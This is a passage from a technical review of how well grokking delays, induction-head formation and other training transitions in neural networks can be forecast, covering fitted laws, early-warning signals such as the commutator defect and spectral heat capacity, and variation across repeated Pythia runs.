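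Their explanation is that the weights also have to change direction. Multiplying every weight by 0.9 keeps their relative sizes the same, so it barely affects which answers the network gives. When ordinary networks grokked, their weights had turned about 47° from their direction at memorization, compared with only about 12° in the blocked runs. The direction also changes about four times more slowly than V falls, so V may indicate when the transition will happen more than it limits it. Truong and colleagues can predict the required angle quite well. From a measurement at modulus 89, they predicted 47.2° for modulus 97, and the observed angle was 47.8°. But a forecaster can learn from this only how far the weights must turn, not how long they will take.

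### A logarithmic law and an exponential one

The same four researchers published the norm-separation law two months earlier. It uses the final norm instead of the threshold. Its proof gives upper and lower bounds that differ by a constant factor, so the law determines how the delay scales but not the number of steps.

*The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* reports 293 runs in which the delay was inversely proportional to the learning rate and to weight decay. The delay's correlation with the logarithm of the norm ratio was 0.91, which is hard to reconcile with the 8% in the later paper. When used to make forecasts at memorization, the law had a mean error of 34.6% over 60 seeds. The threshold seems to be a better reference point than the final norm, since Truong and colleagues found an error of 17.7% with the threshold and 32.8% with the final norm on the 26 held-out runs.

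The norm-separation law also implies no delay when the weights are larger after generalization than at memorization. This held for sparse parity, where the network must work out whether an odd number of certain bits are on. All 15 runs ended with larger weights, and none had a delay. But this is more of an explanation than a forecast, because it depends on the final norm, which is measured after generalization.

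A third paper with the same first author seems at first to contradict both laws. In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) trained an MLP on addition modulo 59 without controlling its weight norm, the square root of V. The norm was always close to 55 when the network generalized, whatever fraction of the pairs they trained it on. They then repeated the training, but once the network had memorized the training pairs, they rescaled the weights after every step to hold the norm at a chosen multiple m of this usual value.

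| Norm held at | Median grokking time (steps) |
|---|---|
| 0.85 × usual value | 1,492 |
| 1.00 × usual value | 4,077 |
| 1.15 × usual value | 13,426 |
| 1.30 × usual value | 27,925 |

The networks grokked at every level, so no particular norm is necessary. Up to about m = 1.25, the time to grok grows in proportion to e^(7.5m), so raising the norm by 15% of its usual value makes grokking take about three times as long. Above that, the growth slows. At m = 1.30, no seed had grokked by step 20,000, but at least 12 of the 16 had by step 30,000, so a limit of 20,000 steps would have made these networks seem unable to grok.

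The logarithmic and exponential laws describe different experiments. In ordinary training the norm is free to fall, and the logarithmic law gives the time it takes to reach the level where networks usually generalize. In the clamped runs the norm is fixed, and the exponential law gives the time a network needs to find the general solution at that norm. The two laws are fairly easy to reconcile. If generalizing is very slow at a high norm and much quicker at a lower one, a freely trained network will make most of its progress late in the norm's decline, at about the same norm each time. V* would then look like a threshold even though networks can generalize above or below it.

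The exponential law is less useful for forecasting because few people clamp the norm. Truong and colleagues also did not test it on held-out runs. One exponent fits four moduli, but each modulus has its own fitted starting level, so forecasting for a new modulus would require at least one clamped run. For an attention model without layer normalization, the exponent was about 15, and holding the norm 15% higher made grokking take about eleven times as long.

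Clamping had only weak effects with layer normalization, presumably because the size of most weights then hardly affects the output. Yet the transformer in the earlier freezing experiment had layer normalization and still failed to grok for 30,000 steps. This may be because its norm was frozen at more than twice the threshold level.

### Whether there is a delay at all

In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) asked which networks have a grokking delay. They trained two-layer transformers of many sizes on half of the pairs for modular division. The smaller networks generalized as soon as they fitted the training data, even when they had more than enough capacity to memorize it.

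Song and Ye explain this as a race. For each size of network, they measured how many epochs (passes through the training data) it takes to generalize on division, and how many it takes to memorize an equal number of random answers. A delay should appear once memorizing is the faster of the two. Memorization time closely followed a fitted formula:

epochs to memorize ≈ 12.07 · e^(11.1f)

Here f is the fraction of the network's capacity that the data would fill. Song and Ye estimated that capacity at 0.785 bits per weight. Data that fill a tenth of the capacity take about 37 epochs to memorize, and data that fill half of it take about 3,100, so larger networks memorize the same data much faster. The network size at which memorizing became faster than generalizing correlated with the size at which all ten seeds began to show a delay, although the two sizes differed by a systematic offset.

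Song and Ye then fitted formulas for both times on primes up to 139 and extrapolated to larger ones. Larger primes come with more data to memorize, and the formulas imply that above about p = 168 no network of any size will grok consistently. At p = 197 and p = 199, none of the sizes they tried had a delay in all ten seeds. This is one of the few fitted forecasts about whether a transition will occur, and it was correct outside the range of the fit. The forecast is fairly loose, though, because some seeds may still grok, and Song and Ye don't treat 168 as an exact boundary.

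### When induction heads form

The induction-head law needs no measurements from the run being predicted. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained language models with 50, 125 and 350 million parameters on a billion tokens of web text each. They varied the batch size B (sequences per update) and the context size C (tokens per sequence). They also included six Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They fitted the law to the 35 models in which induction heads formed.

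To date the change, they gave each checkpoint a random sequence of tokens twice in a row. For each token in the second copy, they measured how much the best head attended to the token that had followed it in the first copy. This score stays low, rises quickly and levels off, so they fitted three straight segments to its curve and took the first bend as the point of emergence. A regression then gave

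updates = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 · C^0.62)

For B = 16 and C = 1,024, this is about 573,800/(2.79 × 73.5), or 2,800 updates. Each update covers 16,384 tokens, so induction heads should start to form after about 46 million tokens.

Doubling the batch size reduces the number of updates before induction heads appear by 23% but increases the number of tokens by 55%, so whether they appear "earlier" depends on the unit. Doubling the context size reduces the number of updates by 35%. Muşat and colleagues derived the opposite effect for their minimal task, where a longer context makes the head form later because it only makes the right item harder to find. With ordinary text, a longer context also puts more tokens into each update and gives the model more repetition to learn from.

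Model size is not in the formula because it made no detectable difference. If size has no effect, a developer could calibrate on small models and apply the result to a large one. But the 95% interval for the effect of size includes nearly a twofold difference between the smallest and largest models. All the evidence above 350 million parameters also comes from Pythia models, which share one batch size and one context size.

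### How well the induction-head law predicts

The predicted and observed numbers of tokens have a correlation of 0.986, but this overstates how well the law predicts, partly because its constants were fitted to the same 35 models. The number of tokens is also the number of updates multiplied by B and C, and the product of B and C varies about 4,000-fold across the models. Both the predicted and observed values include this product, so they would be correlated even if the law predicted updates poorly.

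Aoyama and colleagues tested their law by cross-validation, not by fixing it and then applying it to new batch and context sizes. They fitted the law on 28 of the models, predicted the other seven, and repeated this until every model had been left out once. The law explained between 77% and 93% of the variation in the left-out models (on a logarithmic scale). These are good results, but most of the left-out Pythia models would have had others with the same configuration among the 28.

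They also trained six configurations with two extra seeds each, which allows a more direct check. The observed values below are converted from published means that appear to be base-10 logarithms.

| Batch size | Context size | Observed updates, three seeds | Updates from the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 20,300 | 15,600 |
| 16 | 256 | 6,700 | 6,600 |
| 16 | 1,024 | 3,200 | 2,800 |
| 16 | 2,048 | 2,900 | 1,800 |
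| 128 | 1,024 | 970 | 1,300 |
| 512 | 1,024 | 810 | 780 |

The law is off by about 19% on average and by 37% at worst, although these configurations were part of the original fit. Random variation can't explain most of this error. The standard deviation across seeds ranged from about 2% to 16% and was smallest for the configuration with the worst error.

The law also appears to overestimate how much increasing already large context and batch sizes reduces the number of updates. Doubling the context size from 1,024 to 2,048 reduced the observed number by 11%, compared with 35% under the law, and increasing the batch size from 128 to 512 reduced it by 16%, compared with 40%. Aoyama and colleagues suspect that extra tokens per update eventually stop helping, and that very long contexts may delay induction heads by making the right earlier token harder to find. If so, the law would be least reliable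 for the large batches and long contexts used in big training runs.

For Pythia's batch size of 1,024 and context size of 2,048, the law predicts the first bend in an attention score at about 390 updates, or 820 million tokens. Howe dates the working ability to about 2.1 billion tokens, more than twice as late. Someone who used the law to decide when to test for the ability would start testing long before it appeared.

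### What the training data must contain

A formula for when induction heads form is useful only for runs in which they do form. In experiments by Aoyama and colleagues, the heads didn't form with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer. Short contexts contain few repeated pairs of tokens, so copying from earlier text rarely helps.

To separate the effects of repetition and context size, Aoyama and colleagues fixed the context at 64 tokens and selected passages of real text with more or fewer repeated pairs. More repetition made the attention score rise faster and end higher, but had no clear effect on when it began to rise. With the least repetition, induction heads did not form. Batch and context size therefore seem to control when induction heads form, while repetition controls whether they form and how strongly.

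They then generated artificial text in which they could set two properties, frequency and reliability. Frequency is the share of tokens that have already occurred in the context. Reliability is how often a repeated token is followed by the same token as before. For example, the sequence A B C D E F A B E F has four repeated tokens out of ten, so its frequency is 0.4. Two of the four, A and E, are followed by the same token as the first time, so its reliability is 0.5.

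Aoyama and colleagues trained 60 models on different combinations of the two and fitted a boundary between those that formed induction heads and those that didn't:

minimum reliability ≈ 0.156 / frequency^0.378

For induction heads to form, reliability has to be at least about 0.20 if half of the tokens are repeats, and about 0.37 if a tenth are. Reliability matters more than frequency. At a reliability of 0.1, no induction heads formed at any frequency, even when nine tokens in ten were repeats.

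Near the boundary, at a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3, induction heads formed only when the artificial language had both categories of similar words and a few very common words among many rare ones, as natural languages do. The result also depended on how induction was measured. When each token was drawn independently of the one before, but with a lot of repetition added, no induction heads were detected using the attention score, although other tests showed behaviour that looked like induction.

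The boundary doesn't seem to hold for ordinary text. In 64-token passages of the web text that Aoyama and colleagues used, about 17% of tokens are repeats, and on average only about 7% of these are followed by the same token as before. The formula requires a reliability of about 30%, so a forecaster who applied it to these averages would have predicted that induction heads would never form. Models trained on such passages do form them. A likely reason for the mismatch is that the artificial text spreads repetition evenly, whereas real text has some very reliable repetitions, such as names, among many unreliable ones.

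### Using a law on something new

Both laws forecast the time of a transition that researchers had already studied in detail. A developer could not use either law to predict that some other kind of structure was about to form.

The constants are also tied to one family of set-ups, partly because the formulas leave out anything the researchers held constant. Aoyama and colleagues trained all their own models with a learning rate of 0.0005, so their law has no term for the learning rate, even though it strongly affects grokking. When they refitted the law to the six configurations with three seeds, the exponent for batch size changed from 0.37 to 0.47. The grokking law has been tested only on small algorithmic tasks, with all the training data in every update. Language models rarely train that way, and they may never reach a period when the gradients are small and weight decay causes most of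 the change in the weights.

Recalibrating is reasonable when runs are short. The 103 grokking runs behind the main results of Truong and colleagues took about four and a half hours in total on one graphics card. But calibration requires earlier runs in which the transition happened. No such runs exist for an ability that no model has acquired before, so a forecaster has to look for signs of the transition in the run itself.

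## Signals that change before the behaviour does

Howe's previous-token alarm relies on knowing the components of an induction head. When nobody knows the components of an ability, a warning has to come from something more general, such as the loss, the gradients or the weights. Several researchers have proposed such signals, reasoning partly from physics, where warning signs precede some transitions but not necessarily all of them.

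### Critical slowing down

Suppose a network has settled near a stable point, where the loss curves upward in every direction. Let x be its distance from that point along one direction, and k the curvature in that direction. Gradient descent pulls the network back at a rate proportional to both:

dx/dt = −k·x

After a disturbance, the distance from equilibrium shrinks as x(t) = x(0)·e^(−kt), so the recovery time is about 1/k. If k falls from 1 to 0.01, recovery takes 100 times as long. Physicists call this critical slowing down.

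Minibatch noise keeps disturbing the network. If the noise has a constant strength T, the variance of x settles at T/k, where k is the curvature, so a fall in k from 1 to 0.01 makes the variance 100 times as large. Each disturbance also takes longer to die away, so the correlation between measurements taken one unit of time apart, e^(−k), rises from 0.37 to 0.99. An observer can track the variance and the correlation without knowing what the network is about to learn.

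Whether the curvature falls beforehand depends on the kind of transition. In a second-order transition, the old state turns continuously into the new one. A simple case is the surface

F(x) = a·x²/2 + x⁴/4

While a is positive, the only minimum is at x = 0, and its curvature is a. Once a is negative, there are two minima at x = ±√(−a), which start out close to x = 0. The curvature at x = 0 has to fall to zero before the new minima appear, and an observer can use this fall as a warning as long as a changes slowly enough to collect measurements.

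In a first-order transition, the system jumps between two separate basins. The surface

F(x) = (x² − 1)²/8 − h·x

has one basin near x = −1 and another near x = 1. The right basin becomes the deeper one when h rises above zero. At that moment the left basin still has a curvature of 1, not much less than the 1.14 it had at h = −0.05. A large enough random push can therefore carry the system across with almost no slowing down first. If the noise is too weak for that, the system stays on the left until h reaches about 0.19, where the left basin disappears. Its curvature does fall to zero there, so this version of the jump gives warning.

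The Bayesian switch from pentagon to hexagon in Chen and colleagues' tiny network is first-order, since the posterior moves between two separate regions. Many transitions in training fit neither description. A linear network on a plateau is near a saddle, not a stable point, and the mode it will learn next is already growing. If that mode has a strength of 1 and starts at 0.001, it grows tenfold by t = 1.15, but the network has still learned only 1% of it and the loss has barely moved. This hidden growth can give a warning even though nothing is flattening.

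### Signs of grokking before it happens

The best-known example of a circuit growing before behaviour changes comes from Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They reverse-engineered a small transformer that had grokked modular addition and found that it represented numbers as waves of a few frequencies, which it combined using trigonometric identities. At earlier checkpoints, they measured how well the network did the task when they kept only those frequencies in its output, and how much worse it did on its training pairs when they removed only those frequencies. Both measurements showed the circuit growing while accuracy on unseen pairs was still poor. That accuracy rose later, as weight decay removed the memorized answers.

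This result shows that the abrupt change in accuracy has a gradual cause, but the measurements came from a finished network. To get a warning during a live run, researchers would have to track every frequency, because networks trained with different seeds end up using different ones. They would also have to know that frequencies are the right thing to track.

Tikeng Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues found in *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens* that certain oscillations in the learning curve during the first few epochs forecast grokking much later in training. Their method requires no knowledge of the circuit. It detects the oscillations with a Fourier transform, which splits the curve into frequencies, so it takes very little computation. It forecasts whether a network will grok, which the laws for the grokking delay can't do.

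A fair test of such a forecast would compare it with one based on the settings alone, since the learning rate and weight decay probably affect both the oscillations and the chance of grokking. This baseline can be very hard to improve on. In *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking*, Xu (2026) trained small transformers on six operations modulo 97, at six learning rates and with three seeds each. Four operations grokked at every learning rate and the other two never did, so anyone who knew this pattern could have predicted which runs would grok from the operation alone.

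### Swapping two gradient steps

Xu's own signal depends on the order of two gradient steps. Take two batches of training data, A and B. Update the weights on A and then on B, return to the starting point, and update on B and then on A. The commutator defect is the distance between the two results, divided by the sizes of the two updates:

defect = |θ_AB − θ_BA| / (|η·g_A| × |η·g_B|)

Here θ_AB and θ_BA are the weights after each order, g_A and g_B are the gradients at the starting point, and η is a small fixed step size.

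For example, suppose a model has a single weight w, currently 1, with a loss of w²/2 on batch A and 3(w − 2)²/2 on batch B. With η = 0.1, updating on A and then B takes the weight to 0.9 and then 1.23. The opposite order takes it to 1.3 and then 1.17. The results differ by 0.06, and the updates from the starting point have sizes 0.1 and 0.3, so the defect is 0.06/(0.1 × 0.3), or 2.

If the loss had no curvature, the gradients would be the same everywhere and the order wouldn't matter. Xu therefore uses the defect to measure curvature without calculating a Hessian. But the defect can also rise because the gradients shrink, since the distance between the two results is roughly proportional to the curvature times one gradient, and the formula divides that distance by two gradients. If the gradients shrink to a tenth while the curvature stays the same, the defect rises tenfold. Gradients do shrink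 once a network has memorized its data. The curvature often shrinks too, so smaller gradients may explain little of the rise, but a higher defect doesn't prove that the surface has become more curved.

Xu's alarm goes off when the defect is first above 20 and also more than ten times its baseline. The baseline is the median of the run's first three measurements, and each measurement is a median over several pairs of batches. Measuring five pairs every 100 to 500 steps adds roughly 4–20% to the training computation.

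In *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, Xu (2026) applied the same rule to two more tasks. In SCAN, a transformer translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. In the Dyck task, a transformer trained on only 50 strings of parentheses predicts how many are still open at each position in a string.

| Task | Runs | Runs that grokked | Alarm came first | Lead time (steps) |
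|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular arithmetic, learning rate 0.001 | 18 | 12 | 12 | 600 to 1,600 |
| SCAN, five learning rates | 13 | 12 | 11 | 800 to 112,000 |
| Dyck, six learning rates | 16 | 15 | 15 | 200 to 65,000 |

(Xu's text sometimes gives 14 for Dyck, but the per-run results show 15 with a positive lead.) In the remaining SCAN run that grokked, the alarm never went off.

The lead times depend heavily on when a network counts as having grokked. For SCAN and Dyck, Xu usually requires 98% accuracy on unseen examples at three evaluations in a row, but one part of the paper uses the first step where accuracy reaches 95%. For the three Dyck runs at a learning rate of 0.001, the lower threshold cuts the average lead from about 4,700 steps to 800. For three of the SCAN runs, it cuts the average from about 5,800 to 2,000. So during much of the longer lead, the network could already do the task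 fairly well.

An alarm can also precede grokking every time and still be of little use to a forecaster. Memorizing the training data precedes grokking too, by definition. In those three Dyck runs, the alarm always went off at step 200, but grokking followed at steps 2,900, 4,400 and 7,500. In two SCAN runs that differed only in their seeds, the alarm went off at step 1,500, but one network grokked at step 4,000 and the other at step 16,000.

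### Alarms without grokking

The two operations that never grokked are the best test of false alarms, because Xu trained them with the same weight decay as the others. Their defect rose to 30–50 times its baseline, well above the tenfold mark. In the runs that grokked, it eventually rose at least 513-fold, so the two groups are easy to tell apart afterwards, but their curves overlap early in training.

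The tenfold rise occurs for all six operations, but only four of them grok, so seeing it leaves the chance of grokking at two in three. Xu therefore describes the rise as necessary for grokking but not sufficient. A much higher threshold would separate the operations that grok from those that don't, but it would give somewhat less warning. Calling the other two cases false alarms may be slightly harsh, since some of those networks might have generalized partially, though none got more than 78% of the unseen pairs right.

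The alarm, as Xu defines it, may not even be "necessary" for grokking. The learning-rate sweep included 72 runs of the four operations that grok, but only 43 entered Xu's lead-time analysis, which required a detectable onset. At high learning rates, the defect peaked at only about 20 to 60, barely reaching the threshold, and grokking came so soon that any rise coincided with it.

For SCAN and Dyck, Xu reports no false positives in six control runs without weight decay, but this means only that none of them grokked. Counting false positives requires knowing how many of the six crossed the defect threshold. Removing weight decay also changes training in other ways, so these controls are less informative than the two operations that never grokked.

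Other signals from the same experiments don't carry over well from one task to another, and two that change before grokking in modular arithmetic would have given no warning of it on SCAN. The share of the weights' total movement that lies along a single direction starts to fall before grokking in modular arithmetic and Dyck, but on SCAN it keeps rising through the transition. One component of the attention weights comes to dominate the rest shortly before grokking in modular arithmetic, but only afterwards on Dyck and SCAN.

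### A formula for the lead time

Xu fitted a power law to the 11 SCAN runs with a lead:

lead = 0.149 · t^1.18

Here t is the step at which the network groks. The fit has an R² of 0.990. Because the exponent is above 1, the lead grows faster than the grokking time. Xu argues that this makes the alarm most useful in slow runs, where the wait is longest.

The formula can't hold for long runs. When t is above about 39,000, it gives a lead longer than t, which would put the alarm before the start of training. The slowest SCAN run grokked at step 115,000, and the formula gives it a lead of about 140,000 steps. The actual lead was 112,000. The corresponding formula for Dyck gives impossible leads above about 51,000 steps, and the slowest Dyck run took 68,000.

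The R² is high because the lead is the grokking time minus the alarm time, so it mostly follows the grokking time. In all 11 SCAN runs the alarm went off between steps 700 and 3,000, while the grokking times ranged from 1,700 to 115,000. If we simply assume that the alarm always goes off at step 1,500, the calculated lead is never wrong by more than 1,500 steps, whereas the power law is wrong by about 28,000 steps for the slowest run.

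The formula is also hard to use during a run, because it requires the grokking time, which is what the forecaster wants to predict. The forecaster can work backwards from the time of the alarm, but any alarm before about step 2,400 fits two grokking times. For example, an alarm at step 1,500 fits grokking at about step 4,750 or about step 29,000. An alarm at step 3,000, as in the slowest run, doesn't fit any grokking time.

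Xu's basic observation holds despite these problems. In slow runs, the alarm comes very early as a share of training, at 2.6% of the way to grokking in the slowest SCAN run. But it comes early because its timing varies little between runs, which also makes it a poor predictor of when grokking will follow.

### Whether the defect causes grokking

A signal is more trustworthy if it measures part of the cause of a behaviour, because its link to the behaviour is then less likely to break when the training method changes. Xu tested whether the defect is such a signal by pushing the weights in directions that should raise it. In modular arithmetic, the pushes had no effect, and all 27 runs grokked at around step 3,200. On Dyck, a single push cut the grokking time from about 2,900 steps to 1,500. On SCAN, repeated small pushes seemed to help, while one large push stopped the network from grokking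 within its training budget.

The SCAN speed-up is doubtful. Xu reports a 32% speed-up over the fastest ordinary run, but the altered run grokked at step 8,500 and the ordinary runs at step 9,500 or later, a gain of about 11%. In the learning-rate sweep, ordinary runs at the same learning rate grokked sooner than the altered run, between steps 6,500 and 7,200.

Xu also removed the part of each gradient that lay outside a small set of directions taken from an earlier run. This delayed or prevented grokking on all three tasks. In modular arithmetic, removing three quarters of that part delayed grokking by 600 to 800 steps, whereas doing the same with randomly chosen directions changed the time by fewer than 50 steps. Removing all of it prevented grokking with either set of directions. This isn't surprising, because it confined a network with about 290,000 weights to 16 directions.

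These experiments show that movement outside the main directions matters for grokking, but not that a high defect causes it. In modular arithmetic, the defect seems to be only a symptom. It can still serve as an early warning, but people would have to validate it again for each new task.

### Examples whose losses move together

The commutator defect is a single number, so it can't show what is changing. Hennick and Corlouer, in *From Density Matrices to Phase Transitions in Deep Learning*, get more detail from the losses on individual examples. They reason that a new ability affects many examples in a systematic way. When a network starts to move in the direction that produces the ability, the losses on those examples should begin to fluctuate together, before the network has moved far enough for the ability to work.

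Their method goes like this:

1. Choose a set of probe examples.
2. Record the loss on each probe at regular intervals during training.
3. For a sliding window of recent steps, calculate the covariance between every pair of probes. It is positive if the two losses tend to rise and fall together.
4. Calculate the eigenvalues of the resulting table. Each one gives the size of one independent pattern of joint fluctuation.

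The table is closely related to the influence that Lee and colleagues measured, but it uses the weights that training passes through instead of a random walk around a checkpoint. It therefore takes little computation beyond running the network on the probes.

Hennick and Corlouer track two summaries of the eigenvalues. The spectral heat capacity is the variance of the eigenvalues. The participation ratio is the square of their sum divided by the sum of their squares, which is roughly the number of patterns that contribute.

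| Eigenvalues | Spectral heat capacity | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 4, 1, 1, 1 | 1.69 | 2.58 |
| 8, 2, 2, 2 | 6.75 | 2.58 |

Critical slowing down can move a network from the first row to the second. If the curvature k in one direction falls to a quarter of its value, the variance T/k in that direction quadruples, and one pattern comes to dominate. Hennick and Corlouer prove that this is why the heat capacity gives early warning of second-order transitions.

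In the third row, all the eigenvalues have doubled, so the fluctuations are larger but no better coordinated, yet the heat capacity has quadrupled. A change in the learning rate or the batch size might therefore be mistaken for a warning. The participation ratio doesn't depend on overall scale, which is a good reason to track it alongside the heat capacity.

Which of the two changes first may also be informative. If the heat capacity rises first, a single direction has probably become dominant, whereas if the participation ratio rises first, several directions are loosening at once, and one of them may come to dominate later. The eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue shows which probes are moving together, and a developer could read those probes and try to guess what they have in common.

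The theorem about critical slowing down doesn't cover jumps between separate basins, but some abrupt transitions begin more slowly. In deep linear networks, the weights first turn towards a new direction and then grow along it. Hennick and Corlouer found that the heat capacity changed during the turn, before the growth.

The researchers tested the method on deep linear networks, grokking, the formation of induction heads, and emergent misalignment, in which training a model on narrow examples of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. The signal gave early warning in essentially all of these settings without tuning. This is a wider range of transitions than Xu covers. However, the researchers knew about all of these transitions and could locate them by other means, so the tests are a better measure of whether the signal comes early than of how often it gives false alarms.

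Hennick and Corlouer also stress that the result depends on the choice of probes. If a language model is about to learn to translate Welsh and none of the probes contains Welsh, the recorded losses may not change. In small tasks, a random sample of the data covers nearly everything the network could learn, but for a large model someone has to choose which abilities to watch for, so the method is less general than it first appears.

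### Minibatch noise along a mode

The T/k argument treats the noise as a constant background, but its size changes as a network learns. Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, calculated how it changes in the linear networks from the earlier section on solvable models. For a mode of strength s, of which the network has learned an amount w, the variance of the noise along the mode is

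D = (η/b) · L² · 2(s − w)² · w^(4(L−1)/L)

Here η is the learning rate, b is the batch size and L is the number of layers. The formula assumes that the labels are exact and that each mode evolves separately. The noise is tiny at the start, when w is tiny, peaks at w = 0.5s with two layers and w = 0.6s with four, and disappears once w reaches s. The noise behaved in much the same way in experiments that didn't fully meet the assumptions.

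The noise peaks during the transition, when the mode is growing fastest. Without noise, the mode grows at the rate L(s − w)·w^(2(L−1)/L), and D is proportional to the square of this rate, so the two peak together. In a two-layer network with s = 1 and a starting value of 0.001, this happens at t = 3.45, after the mode has passed 10% of its final value at t = 2.35. Corlouer and colleagues conclude that the noise can predict when a network will have fully learned a feature, since the peak comes before that point. But the transition is already under way by then, and an observer can't recognize a peak until it has passed, so the peak is a way to detect the transition rather than forecast it.

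The rise towards the peak starts much earlier. With two layers, D is proportional to w² while w is small, so D has already grown tenfold by about t = 0.58. However, the observer has to know which mode to measure the noise along. In a linear network, the calculation that identifies the mode also gives the time of the transition, so measuring the noise adds nothing to the forecast.

Errors in the labels can remove the peak. In a two-layer network, there is no peak if the standard deviation of the errors is more than half the strength of the mode. As the errors grow, the peak disappears first for weak modes, which are also the modes a network learns last.

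The result also weakens the argument from T/k. Fluctuations can grow because the noise T has grown while the curvature k has stayed the same, so an observer who sees only the fluctuations can't tell whether a stable state is becoming less stable or a transition is already under way.

In the paper's experiments, SGD learned the modes from strongest to weakest, the same order as ordinary gradient descent, but usually more slowly. Although the formulas behind derived forecasts leave out minibatch noise, the calculated order of stages should therefore hold up fairly well in noisy training, at least in linear networks. The calculated times would need a correction.

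### What a developer could do with an alarm

The signals that identify what is coming depend on what someone has already learned from another network. Nanda and colleagues' frequencies work for modular addition, and Howe's previous-token heads work for induction. The defect and the heat capacity, like the LLC, need no such knowledge, but a change in any of them indicates only that something may be changing or about to change. Hennick and Corlouer's eigenvectors give more detail. A developer can use them to find the affected examples, but not to identify the structure that will handle those examples or to tell whether it will be harmful.

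Combining the two kinds may make sense. A general alarm could run throughout training, and each time it went off, developers could run specific tests and save extra checkpoints. Whether this is practical depends mostly on the false alarm rate and on how common real transitions are.

Wang and colleagues' grokking alarm caught four of five transitions but also went off in half of the runs that didn't grok. If one in ten stretches of a long training run contained a transition that matters, an alarm with those rates would go off correctly in 8% of the stretches and falsely in 45%, so only about 15% of the alarms would be right. If half the stretches contained a transition, about 62% of the alarms would be right.

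These rates come from very small samples, and another signal could do better. But an alarm that looks good in a set of runs chosen because they grok can be wrong most of the time in a run where transitions are rare. False alarms hardly matter if the response is to save a few extra checkpoints. Stopping a large training run is far more expensive, and an alarm that is wrong five times out of six would not justify it.

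## How much timing and structure vary between repeated runs

Differences between seeds limit the accuracy of a forecast that uses only a run's settings. A forecast that also uses measurements from the run can do better, as Howe's previous-token alarm did.

Researchers can measure the total spread between runs by training the same set-up many times with different seeds, then comparing when each transition occurs and what it produces. They can also copy a network partway through a run, change the copy slightly, and train both networks on identical batches, which helps to find when in training the differences arise.

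### Ten runs of each language model

Much of the evidence comes from repeated runs of Pythia. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added nine runs to the original at each of five model sizes, for a total of ten per size. Each run has its own seed, which changes both the starting weights and the contents of the batches. To find stages, the paper calculated statistics of the weights at each checkpoint, such as their overall size and variance, and fitted a hidden Markov model, which assigns every checkpoint to one of a few states. With five states, a normal run has four transitions. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of each transition's time, in thousands of steps. A full run is 143,000 steps.

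| Parameters | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 5 ± 0.7 | 38 ± 3.5 | 72 ± 2.2 | 108 ± 2.7 |
| 31 million | 7 ± 0.7 | 42 ± 2.6 | 69 ± 2.1 | 104 ± 2.0 |
| 70 million | 6 ± 0.6 | 28 ± 3.1 | 58 ± 3.3 | 94 ± 2.5 |
| 160 million | 2 ± 0 | 18 ± 0.8 | 61 ± 1.5 | 100 ± 1.6 |
| 410 million | 18 ± 22.6 | 35 ± 24.1 | 73 ± 20.9 | 114 ± 4.9 |

The seeds agree closely at the four smaller sizes but not at 410 million parameters, even though the table leaves out two abnormal runs. Van der Wal and colleagues have no explanation for the disagreement. It is also unclear how these transitions relate to new abilities, if at all. A model with five states will divide even a gradual drift into segments, and every run followed the same learning-rate schedule, which affects how the weights change.

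In the two abnormal runs, the loss spiked and accuracy fell. Both runs made the second transition early and never made the third, and their weights looked unusual long before their accuracy suffered. A regression on the time spent in each state accounted for 99% of the variation in final accuracy across the ten runs. But it was fitted to those same runs and used the states from all of training, and most of the variation came from the two abnormal runs. When van der Wal and colleagues left out the later part of training, they needed at least the first 120,000 steps, or 84% of the total, for a reliable prediction.

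### Similar times, different structures

Individual attention heads are easier to interpret than statistics of all the weights. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) measured attention to the previous token in nine seeds at each of four Pythia sizes. Across all 36 runs, a single curve based only on the training step accounted for 95% of the variation in the strongest head's attention. The curve rose between steps 512 and 2,000. The heads' locations were much less consistent. In the 14-million-parameter models, the heads tended to form in layer 3 with some seeds and layer 4 with others.

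*Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) describes the same pattern for heads that help a model interpret ambiguous words, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". In all nine seeds examined, attention to the clarifying word changed most between steps 1,000 and 2,000. The strongest head was in layer 3 for about half of the seeds and in layer 4 for the rest. Swapping two heads within a layer doesn't change a transformer's output, but the layers run in order, so a head's layer determines which other heads can use its output.

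The agreement on timing is partly due to the wide gaps between Pythia's checkpoints, which can hide differences of several hundred steps. Howe measured much more often and found a clear spread between seeds. Seed variation is moderate for the transitions with fitted laws. Aoyama and colleagues found tight intervals for induction heads, and in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) the grokking delay typically varied by 8%, and by up to 18% near the settings where networks stop grokking.

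Runs can also share stages while their predictions diverge. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compares the next-token probabilities of five seeds at each Pythia size. The models became more alike between steps 16 and 256, as they all learned how common each token is. From step 256 to about 2,000 they diverged sharply, because each started to use context differently. The loss kept falling throughout. After that, around the time induction heads form, the larger models slowly became more alike again, while the smallest ended up about as far apart as they had started. These phases came at roughly the same steps for every size, although Fehlauer and colleagues warn that the rising learning rate early in training may have affected the pattern.

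How much structure varies between runs depends on the level of detail researchers examine. In *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025), four training runs of Hoogland and colleagues' small language model, each with a different seed, had slightly different stage boundaries but very similar large-scale structure.

### Abilities that only some runs acquire

Repeated runs sometimes differ in whether an ability appears at all. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* tests whether Pythia models can finish repeating a string of numbers. All ten seeds with 160 million or 410 million parameters learned to do this, but some of the smaller models never did, and the others learned at widely varying steps.

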